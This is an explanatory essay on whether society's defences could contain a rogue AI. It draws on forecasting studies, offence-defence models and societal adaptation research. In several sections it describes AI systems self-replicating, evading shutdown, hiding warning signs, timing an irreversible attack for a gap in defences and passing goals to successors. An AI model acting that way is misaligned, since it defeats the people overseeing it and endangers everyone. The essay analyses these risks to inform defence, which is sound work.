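# Can defences keep a rogue AI's harms manageable, or could some catastrophic actions outpace them?

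## What do the two sides disagree about?

When attackers use a flaw in a widely used program to break into computers, somebody notices, the software's maker writes a patch, and the owners install it. People lose money and data in the meantime, sometimes a great deal of both, but the patch stops the harm from growing and blocks further attacks through the same flaw. When a contagious pathogen gets loose in a city, travellers have carried it elsewhere by the time doctors recognise the disease, and it is too late to contain it. Officials can slow the spread and laboratories can develop a vaccine, but if the vaccine takes a year, people will die before it arrives.

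An AI system that escaped its developer's control might do harm that society could contain, or catastrophic harm that happened too fast to contain. Forecasters and AI researchers disagree about whether society would have adequate defences in place before such a system could do catastrophic harm.

A *rogue AI* pursues ends that its developer and operator did not authorise, and they cannot reliably direct or stop it. An agent that breaks a rule during a test but halts when an engineer ends the run meets only the first half of that definition. The *defence process* is the repeating cycle in which people notice a threat, estimate its size, build a countermeasure and check the result. A software patch is the product of one such cycle. An *irreversible action* is one whose worst effects nobody can prevent or repair after a certain point, which may come long before anyone sees the damage. Defence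 against irreversible actions is possible, but it must be ready before the action starts, so people have to learn from tests, near misses and forecasts rather than from the catastrophe itself.

A person using an AI system to commit a crime is a separate case, because the system is doing what its user asks. *Extinction of the human species*, an article on what might end humanity and how likely it is, also distinguishes between humans waging war with AI and the loss of control over a highly capable, misaligned system. It treats both as pathways to catastrophe, and the second as the one most directly linked to extinction. Many defences work in both cases. For example, patching a server makes it harder for either a human or a rogue agent to break in. But when an AI acts on its own, there may be no culprit to arrest or account to close.

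### The two positions

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 forecasters and researchers for the best arguments on each side. Most of the case for both sides comes from their answers.

Sceptics of catastrophe expect weak AI systems to misbehave in small, visible ways before strong ones do, prompting people to develop defences while the stakes are still low. They also argue that a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong within a short time. The system has to acquire the ability, form a goal that calls for mass harm, get past its developer's safeguards, gain the means to act in the physical world (where robots are still unreliable and new technology spreads slowly), and beat defenders who have AI systems of their own. Failure at any step ends the attempt, so safeguards that are very good but imperfect can together provide strong protection.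 Sceptics add that humans live in so many places and conditions that even a terrible attack would leave people able to respond. They regard scenarios of sudden doom as theoretical, with little evidence for any of the steps involved.

The concerned side argues that survival requires a long run of successes, because defenders have to be ready for every catastrophic action and one gap is enough for disaster. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, a problem researchers call *alignment*. Companies and states have commercial and strategic reasons to keep building such systems anyway. Progress is fast, which leaves little time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its full form. Under the *instrumental convergence* hypothesis, a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. A system that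 wants to avoid shutdown has a motive to hide the early warnings that the sceptics rely on. Past technologies are a poor guide, and if an action is irreversible, there is no chance to learn from the first failure.

Two people can agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree about whether defences will keep up. Suppose both expect that an AI system could carry out a particular attack in 2035. One expects an adequate defence by 2033, because they think tests will reveal the danger early and governments will pay for the response. The other doesn't expect one until 2038. They disagree only about how early the warning will come and how long the defence will take to build.

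In the forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected, sceptics and concerned participants had similar expectations about one level of AI capability but disagreed about how quickly AI would gain power in the world as a result. Asked about AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, and they gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist without wide deployment, compared with 4% among concerned participants. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

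### How deep the disagreement goes

The 22 people took part in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with an outstanding forecasting record) had put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side materially, so the institute had reason to try something more intensive than ordinary debate.

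The Institute recruited eleven sceptics for the new study, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the probability of extinction below 1%. It matched them with eleven concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested the first of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a private forum, questioned outside experts, and every two weeks joined a video call with one member of the other camp, where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end both groups could state the opposing case well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their remaining disagreement.

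The two groups still disagreed widely about whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so complete that the world's population stays below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, which is still more than 160 times higher. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group, a much smaller ratio but still a large disagreement. The sceptics may have thought mass death more likely than extinction because remote survivors are hard to reach, or because they expected society to respond successfully once the killing had begun.

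The two groups disagreed most about the risk that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction. The concerned group's median probability of this happening by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. Both groups thought human misuse of AI was unlikely to cause extinction, with medians of 0.5% among the concerned and 0.03% among the sceptics.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to four questions: how long it will take AI to far surpass humans in all relevant domains, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how adequately society will respond to the dangers. The last concerns defence most directly, but it is related to the others. Slower progress gives institutions more time, and if killing everyone is difficult, survivors can respond. The concerned and sceptical groups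 both thought it quite possible that AI would bring at least one severely bad outcome (extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low well-being) within a thousand years, with median forecasts of 40% and 30% respectively. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries, which would leave society far more time to prepare.

Different starting points underlay the four drivers. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a short summary of an interview with Karger, adds that the camps disagreed about humanity's ability to coordinate and regulate, and that sceptics saw the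 world as more resilient.

### What would change their minds

Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might shift the long-run forecasts, and the Institute picked the most promising. Participants spent about ten minutes each on most of these questions and about an hour on four of them. The table shows some results. "Risk" is each group's median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the researchers calculated the "if not" figures from the participants' other answers.

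| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown (one-hour forecast) | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events (one-hour forecast) | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% | 5% | 17% / 23.4% |
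| The same, ten-minute forecast | 0.2% | 0.32% / 0.10% | 9% | 37% / 23.3% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 80% | 21% / 21% |
| Enforced international agreements pause AI development for six months or more | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% | 5% | 9% / 21.8% |
| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% |

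The two groups mostly wanted different evidence before changing their views. Concerned participants would respond to news about alignment, above all if leading alignment researchers changed their minds. Sceptics cared little about theory, but would respond to new lethal technologies or to an AI that had swung an election on its own.

The strongest shared crux was the first question in the table. It concerns whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The replication tests and rogue-agent incidents of 2026 are now relevant to this question. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much each question would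 narrow a pair's disagreement on average, weighting each answer by its likelihood. For 49 pairs, this question, in its short or long version, would narrow the disagreement most.

Yet for the median pair, learning what evaluators found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptic in that pair forecast 0.20% and the concerned participant 22.9%. If evaluators found the abilities, the sceptic's forecast would rise only to 0.22% and the concerned participant's to 30.5%, widening the gap. The expected convergence comes mainly from the case where evaluators find nothing and the concerned participant's forecast falls to 19.4%. The median sceptic, unlike the one in this pair, would have raised their forecast tenfold if evaluators found the abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance.

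The two deadly events in the table's second row, which the study calls *escalating warning shots*, did even less to close the gap. For the median pair, the ten-minute version of the question closed it by about 1%, and the one-hour version widened it by about 0.9%. A sceptic who trusts the defence process can expect an early disaster, even one in which AI causes mass deaths, to set that process going. One sceptic, under the alias James, wrote that a positive finding on replication "likely would lead humans to ramp up alignment and guardrail efforts". For someone who reasons like this, a frightening test result raises both the danger and the expected quality of the defence, so their forecast may change little.

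A second, larger disaster is different because it shows that the first did not lead to an adequate response. That is presumably why the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if both happened. The sceptics thought this sequence very unlikely, and it would mean that AI was more dangerous, and less well controlled by society, than they had thought.

Some concerned participants also thought a warning could be good news. One said that evaluations thorough enough to expose the replication abilities by 2030 would leave them a bit less worried. Another thought the same finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer, and could not tell which effect would be larger. In the one-hour forecast, the concerned group's median fell to 17% on the assumption that the two deadly events had taken place. I would not rely on that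 number, since the median moved the other way in the ten-minute version and each group had only eleven members.

Real events moved the concerned group more clearly than the arguments did. Six of its members lowered their forecasts during the study and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited policy responses. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention. One member went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown of AI research now looked more achievable, and another went from 21% to 18% after deciding that the EU and the US would probably adopt somewhat useful regulation. Forecasts also depended on which policy was assumed. A US testing requirement left both groups' medians unchanged, while an enforced international pause would have cut the concerned group's median to 9%. These figures don't isolate the effect of a policy, because most participants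 treated the policy partly as a sign of what else had happened by 2030, such as an alarming event that might have led a government to pass strict laws.

### Newer forecasts

These results date from the spring of 2023. The participants were few, the Institute chose them because they disagreed, and nobody has a record of accuracy on questions that run to 2100. In one online competition that compared superforecasters with other participants, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. The medians are best read as a measure of how far apart informed people can remain after weeks of argument.

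*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a more recent survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the rogue-agent incidents of that July. The survey asked about AI killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. This is a lower threshold than in either of the 2023 questions, so comparing the results does not show whether opinion has shifted. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed matters because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen next, with some expecting warning events to trigger protective mandates before the death toll reached the threshold.

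Most experts and superforecasters expect warnings of some sort. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Forecasters thought the most likely sources were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, so many of these events would not involve a rogue AI. Still, the same experts gave a catastrophe on the 10% scale by 2050 a 1% chance under slow progress and a 5% chance under rapid progress. They evidently expect that the smaller harm usually won't lead to the larger one, whether because people intervene or because the larger harm is hard to bring about.

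Another survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, only one of which is AI systems pursuing unintended goals. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts judged that if nobody acts to reduce the risks, 18 of the 24 are more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations", the number of such risks fell to five. The second estimate assumes that people adopt the mitigations, and the sceptics and the concerned disagree about whether they will do so in time.

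The median expert and the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute noted that the order did not meet the terms of the question because Anthropic had already released both models.

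## What has to be true for a defence to arrive in time?

Most forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expect AI to cause at least one serious but limited disaster by 2050. Such a disaster would be useful as a warning only if defenders still had enough time to act on it.

Defenders have to meet two deadlines. The first comes before any attack, because they need an adequate defence in place by the time the harmful action becomes possible. The *warning time*, W, runs from when people recognise that an action will become possible to when it does. The *build time*, D, runs from the same recognition to when an adequate defence is in place, so it includes the time spent deciding what to do and finding the money. D might be a few days for a software patch and a year or more for a vaccine. If D is longer than W, there is an *exposure window* of D minus W, in which the action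 is possible but the defence isn't yet adequate. If people recognise the danger only after the action has become possible, W is negative and the window is longer than D.

Once an attack has started, defenders must stop it before it becomes irreversible. Their *response time* is the time they need to detect the attack, decide what to do and do it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" means existential risk) compares this to stopping a car. The car covers some distance while the driver reacts and more while the brakes work, so even with perfect brakes it will hit an obstacle that appears too close.

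A defence can be ready before an attack and still respond too slowly. A company could install an alarm for agents that copy themselves to outside computers years before any agent could do it. If the copying takes ten minutes and the engineer on duty takes an hour to read the alarm, the agent still gets out. Likewise, engineers who can disconnect a server within seconds won't do so if nobody has yet built a way to detect the attack. These two problems need different remedies. Extra money and an earlier start can get a defence ready sooner, but they do little about the engineer's delay. To deal with that, the company has to let software make the decision or make the copying slower.

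Some defences don't depend on response time because they make the attack impossible. For example, an agent can't misuse a password it never had. These defences only need to be in place before the attack, while those that interrupt an attack in progress must also work quickly.

Rapid AI progress could hurt defenders at both stages. New models, or weapons that AI helps invent, might appear sooner than anyone expects, which would shorten W. AI systems might also act much faster than the people they replace, leaving defenders less time during an attack. AI Impacts replies that AI should also help defenders detect risks and respond to them faster. This reply is more convincing for detection and execution, which software can handle, than for decisions that people want to keep for themselves, such as whether to take a hospital's computers offline.

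### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose people recognise that in 6 months AI systems will be able to carry out a certain catastrophic attack, and that an adequate defence will take 18 months. The exposure window is then 12 months. If rogue AI systems make serious attempts at random times, at an average rate of 0.1 a year, and each attempt during the window has a 20% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 2%. The 20% already allows for the possibility that someone stops the attack while it is under way, so a faster response would lower it.

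The window is the difference between two times, so a modest improvement in either can shrink it a lot. If defenders cut D by a third, from 18 months to 12, they halve the window and the risk. Six more months of warning would do the same. Helen Toner's *adaptation buffer*, the time between when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available, can provide some of that warning.

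Planning around the average warning time would be a mistake. Suppose a defence takes 12 months to build, and W is equally likely to be 0 or 24 months. There is an even chance of a year-long exposure window, although the average warning of 12 months suggests there will be none. Having 12 months to spare if the warning is long does not protect anyone if there is no warning.

### An attacker that chooses its moment

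The 2% figure also assumes that attempts happen at random times, but an AI that can plan might wait for the exposure window. At a rate of 0.1 attempts a year, we should expect about one attempt in a decade. If its timing is random, it has a one in ten chance of falling in a window that lasts a year. If the AI saves its only attempt for the window, the chance of catastrophe rises from 2% to 20%, even though the average rate over the decade is the same. An AI that waits also leaves a clean record until then, so anyone who estimates the rate from past incidents will probably underestimate it.

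Human attackers face a similar choice. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled a country that holds a secret means of attacking a rival's computers, such as a *zero-day*, a software flaw that the software's makers and users don't know about. The country may be able to use the flaw only once, but if it waits for a more important occasion, somebody may fix the flaw first. The best moment depends partly on the flaw's persistence, meaning how well it stays secret if nobody uses it, and its stealth, meaning how well it stays secret after use (University of Michigan, *U-M researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack*). According to The Conversation's *New cyber attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet*, more persistence is a reason to wait longer, while more stealth is a reason to act sooner.

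A rogue AI planning a single irreversible action needs its method to keep working until it acts (persistence) more than it needs the method to remain usable afterwards (stealth), because it plans no later attack. It has reason to wait while its chances are improving and to act before the defence is finished. If defenders announce when the defence will be ready, they also tell the AI how long it has to act.

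The same logic can force an AI to act early. Developers often retrain or replace their models, so a model may expect to lose its goals or its access before a good moment comes. It would then have to choose between a poor chance now and no chance later. It might also act early because it overestimates its chances. In either case, a failed attempt would warn people while they could still respond.

I don't think this is much of a guarantee. Being replaced may not set back a model's goals if its successor will share them. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, which covers a July 2026 interview with the philosopher, raises the possibility that a scheming model could pass its objectives on to a successor it helps design. A large number of attempts is also dangerous, even if each is likely to fail. If ten systems each make an attempt with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one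 succeeds is 26%, unless people learn enough from early failures to stop the later attempts.

### Many threats at once

Defenders have to deal with more than one threat. Suppose there are ten, and defenders have a 95% chance of being ready in time for each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that they are ready for all ten is about 60%. To raise that to 95%, they would need about a 99.5% chance of being ready for each threat.

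The outcomes probably aren't independent. At one extreme, a single factor, such as whether governments take the danger seriously, could decide all ten. Defenders would then be ready for every threat or for none, and the chance of being ready for all ten would be 95%. But defences can compete for the same money and engineers, so that finishing one on time makes another late. If no two defences were ever late together, the chance of being ready for all ten would be 50%. The expected number of late defences is 0.5 in every case.

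Correlation may improve the chance that every defence is ready, but it also makes failures more likely to happen together. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* points out that if AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, people will be less prepared at any given level of capability. Suppose there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. For each threat, defenders have a 79% chance of being ready if progress is rapid and a 99% chance if it is slow, which still averages 95%. Their chance of being ready for all ten threats is 74% overall, which is better than under independence. But if progress is rapid, that chance is only 9%, and on average about two defences are late. The same officials and emergency workers might then have to deal with two disasters at once.

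A late defence doesn't always lead to a catastrophe. In the independent case, if each late defence leaves a year-long window with the 2% risk from the earlier example, the total risk across all ten threats is about 1%. An AI that can wait for an opening and pick whichever threat has one is much more dangerous. There is a 40% chance that at least one defence is late, and if the AI then has a 20% chance of success, the risk is about 8%. That figure is conditional on such an AI existing and wanting to cause a catastrophe, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1%. Still, the argument that defenders must close every gap is strongest when the attacker can search for gaps.

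Multiplying probabilities also supports the sceptics' point that an attack can fail at any step. If an attack needs five independent steps, each with an even chance of working, it succeeds only about 3% of the time.

### What happens when both sides get stronger

AI will probably strengthen both attackers and defenders, and it isn't obvious who will gain more. The *offence-defence balance* is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop them. Some scholars had treated this as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, they need $6 million to beat one who spends $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argued that the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

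A wall along half of a country's border does little good, because invaders can go around it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, which France built along part of its eastern border but didn't extend along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France's defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

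They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program contains ten flaws that nobody knows about, and an attacker and a defender each look for them. The defender patches whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. On average, the number of usable flaws is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender misses. This is what the formula gives when both sides find the same number:

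| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Later the defender has found so many that most of the attacker's discoveries are useless. But if a single flaw is enough for a catastrophe, the defender has to find nearly all of them. When each side has found nine of the ten flaws, the attacker still has 0.9 usable flaws on average, the same as when each side has found only one.

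The model assumes that each side finds flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern holds even if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. This overlap could matter if both sides use similar AI tools. New flaws are a bigger problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated flaw-finding to favour defence decisively in the long run if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

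The pattern also depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack, which is doubtful for missile defence. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, an attack with ten missiles gets one through on average, and an attack with a hundred gets ten through. The ship can't keep adding interceptors to stop the rest, because they would get in each other's way, so more investment by both sides keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, so we can't infer from their result whether defence would eventually win there.

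The model also doesn't show how long the defender would take to win, because it has a single round in which both sides use everything they have. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they hadn't explored this in depth. A defender who is sure to win at high levels of investment could still face an exposure window of years in the middle rows of the table.

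The defender also has to keep investing. If the attacker finds all ten flaws in a system while the defender still finds only one, the attacker can use the other nine. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many organisations are in roughly this position. These organisations run old software with too few security staff, and they tend to spend much more only after an attack has hurt them.

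### A race that can tip either way

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an attack and a defence whose strengths change over time. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and they describe the paper as preliminary. The defender builds up a stock of prevention by closing off ways to cause an irreversible disaster, while the attacker's growing capability wears the stock down by opening new ones. The risk at any moment is proportional to a × e^(−θP), where a is the attacker's capability, P is the stock of prevention and θ measures how much each unit of prevention reduces the risk. Prevention also slows the growth of the attacker's capability, because the attacker has less to gain from becoming more capable.

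The same rate of defensive work can succeed or fail, depending on where the two sides start. If the attacker starts weak and the defender has already built up enough prevention, the attacker's capability shrinks and the risk falls towards zero. If the attacker starts strong and there is little prevention, the attacker opens new ways to attack faster than the defender can close them, so the stock of prevention runs out and the risk grows without limit. A defender who starts late may therefore never catch up, even at a pace that would once have been enough.

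Nagaraj and Lee also compare the cost of detecting attacks with the cost of removing a dangerous option, for instance by taking away an agent's access to a payment system. Detection has to keep up with the attacker, so it costs more the faster the attacker's capability grows. In their illustrative numbers, the total cost of detection is 5 units if the attacker's capability isn't growing and 50 if it grows by 9% per period. Removing the option costs 2 units in both cases. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that these costs aren't directly comparable, because detection limits reversible harm while removal prevents irreversible harm.

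Their conclusion that only prevention works against irreversible harm depends heavily on their starting assumption that detection can't stop an irreversible action. This amounts to assuming that the response is always too slow. The model is useful for dangers where that is true, but it can't show which dangers those are. Removal is also possible only for some dangers. For example, a bank can cancel an agent's password, but nobody can withdraw knowledge that is already public.

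The model uses invented numbers, leaves out chance, and doesn't let the defender's capability grow as a separate quantity. That last omission matters because sceptics expect defenders to have increasingly capable AI. Nagaraj and Lee say that the attacker's growth rate determines which side of each threshold the system is on, and nobody has estimated that rate.

The most important difference between the two models is whether the attacker can run out of openings. The program in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has ten flaws, so a defender who keeps looking will eventually find them all. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a stronger attacker keeps creating new openings, and the defender may never finish.

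### Learning from failure

People usually improve their defences after something goes wrong. That works only if they survive the first failure with the means to build a better defence, and have enough time to build it before a worse attack becomes possible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, warned in 2021 that people will have less time if highly capable AI agents follow soon after the first serious warnings.

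*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* argues that people can correct mistakes along the way if AI systems improve their successors gradually, but must specify what they want perfectly in advance if the improvement is a single irreversible process.

People may also learn about the wrong kind of attacker from past incidents. Nagaraj and Lee also model attackers who can choose between small targets and a shared system that many institutions rely on. Those who want money mostly avoid the shared system, while those who want to do as much harm as possible attack it. In one example, only 5% of attackers are destructive, but they cause all of the worst 4% of outcomes. They don't appear in the incident record until they attack, so collecting more data on ordinary crime doesn't reveal how dangerous they are. An AI that waits for a good opportunity to attack would be missing from the record for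 the same reason.

Nagaraj and Lee suggest that financial supervisors use *reverse stress tests*, in which they assume the system has collapsed and work backwards to find an attack that could have caused it. This lets them look for a fatal weakness before it causes a real collapse, although they can still miss an attack that nobody thinks of.

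## Why do some expect society to keep the harms manageable?

Road deaths rose as cars spread during the twentieth century. Around 1970 they began to fall, although the number of vehicles kept growing and cars got no slower. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* attributes the fall to seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones, as well as speed limits, safety campaigns and new attitudes to drink-driving.

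Some people expect society to keep AI's harms manageable by adapting to AI as it did to cars. But road safety improved only after decades of deaths. During that time, society could survive any single crash and learn from it, which may not be true of an AI catastrophe. AI also changes much faster than cars did, so anyone who makes this argument has to explain how society could keep up.

### Changing society instead of the AI

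Most attempts to reduce the risks of advanced AI work on the AI itself. For example, developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests or limit who can use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines *adaptation* as taking the AI's abilities and their spread as given and changing other things so that they do less harm. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

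They argue that adaptation will become more necessary as AI gets cheaper to build. In 2020, the computing needed to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. With so many developers, some will leave out safeguards, and anyone who can download a model may be able to remove its safeguards cheaply.

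Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step defence cycle in which a society forecasts the risks, compares possible responses, then implements the best ones and measures whether they work. They call a society resilient if it is good at repeating this cycle. The cycle can start before a disaster. For example, two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to become widespread.

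A response can make the dangerous use of AI less likely (avoidance), stop that use from doing its initial harm (defence), or limit the damage that follows (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues apply these three categories to an example in which people lose control to AI without an AI escaping or seizing power. Companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better than people. Its work becomes so hard to check that they also need AI auditors. Eventually AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and nobody can oversee them effectively. If the systems' goals conflict with human ones, the result could be an existential catastrophe. The table shows the measures Bernardi and colleagues suggest and an obvious way each type could fail.

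| Type of measure | Examples | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Limit automation in high-stakes roles until AI proves trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs | Organisations that automate first gain an advantage, so others press for exemptions |
| Defence | Require human approval, audit decisions before anyone acts on them, protect whistleblowers | People get used to approving whatever the AI proposes |
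| Remedy | Remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, share reports of incidents | The agencies that should remove the AI already depend on it |

The cycle could also be too slow. People took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they understood them well, and AI's role in causing harm is often much less direct than smoking's. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, which would be especially serious if even a short delay made a harm permanent.

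Avoidance and defence can partly answer this objection, because people can put them in place before anything goes wrong. In the example, people also get many chances to do so, since they can refuse each handover of power. They get no such chances if an AI escapes and acts suddenly. Bernardi and colleagues use the example to show where people could intervene, and they don't claim that their measures would work, even in the gradual case.

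Adapting well to one danger also doesn't guarantee success against another. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. A hospital with its own generator can cope with an attack on the power grid, but the generator won't help if an AI alters its patients' records.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

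Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that governments would fail if they tried to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely, because a given capability gets cheaper after it first appears. Even as the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, matching last year's best model quickly gets cheaper. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

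She compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer to prepare. Governments could help the operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, and developers could build the newest models into defensive software before attackers have anything as good. Against biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability or forecasting it earlier. When OpenAI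 reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

A society's preparedness could also inform decisions about when to release a model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same open-weight model can be too dangerous for one society and acceptable for another that is better able to absorb the harm. Applying this idea requires a way to measure readiness, and researchers don't fully agree on what to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between preserving an existing system and changing it. For example, a hospital can preserve its services during a cyberattack by going back to paper records, or it can replace its insecure software beforehand so that an attack is less likely to succeed.

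Toner has two reservations about her own strategy. First, progress may be too fast. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Second, even with a single threat, the buffer might be too short, or somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer may already be short in cybersecurity. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has used the open-weight model Kimi K3 to discover new vulnerabilities.

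Her other reservation is that the argument is about people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover. Society has long dealt with the misuse of new tools, but it has no experience with machines more capable than people.

Timing is also a problem, because a rogue AI that is itself one of the best models would have the capability from the start. A criminal who can't get access to those models has to wait until the capability spreads, so defenders can use the whole buffer. Defenders would need earlier warning of such an AI's capabilities, from forecasts or from tests on weaker systems. The buffer would still help against cheaper models that went rogue later.

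Sceptics expect small early failures, which might provide some warning. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* suggests that an AI that poorly understands its situation might pursue a misaligned goal much less ambitious than taking over the world.

### Resilience or restriction

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should concentrate on resilience instead of taking extraordinary powers over AI companies. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harms nobody has yet seen, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal process of government.

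They estimate that the public is at most a few months behind the most advanced AI, because developers sell access to their leading models and open-weight models follow soon after. Restricting access therefore delays the public by only months. For a longer delay, governments would have to control which models anyone could release, and they would demand ever more control as AI improved. A society that relied on these controls could also be very vulnerable if a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train.

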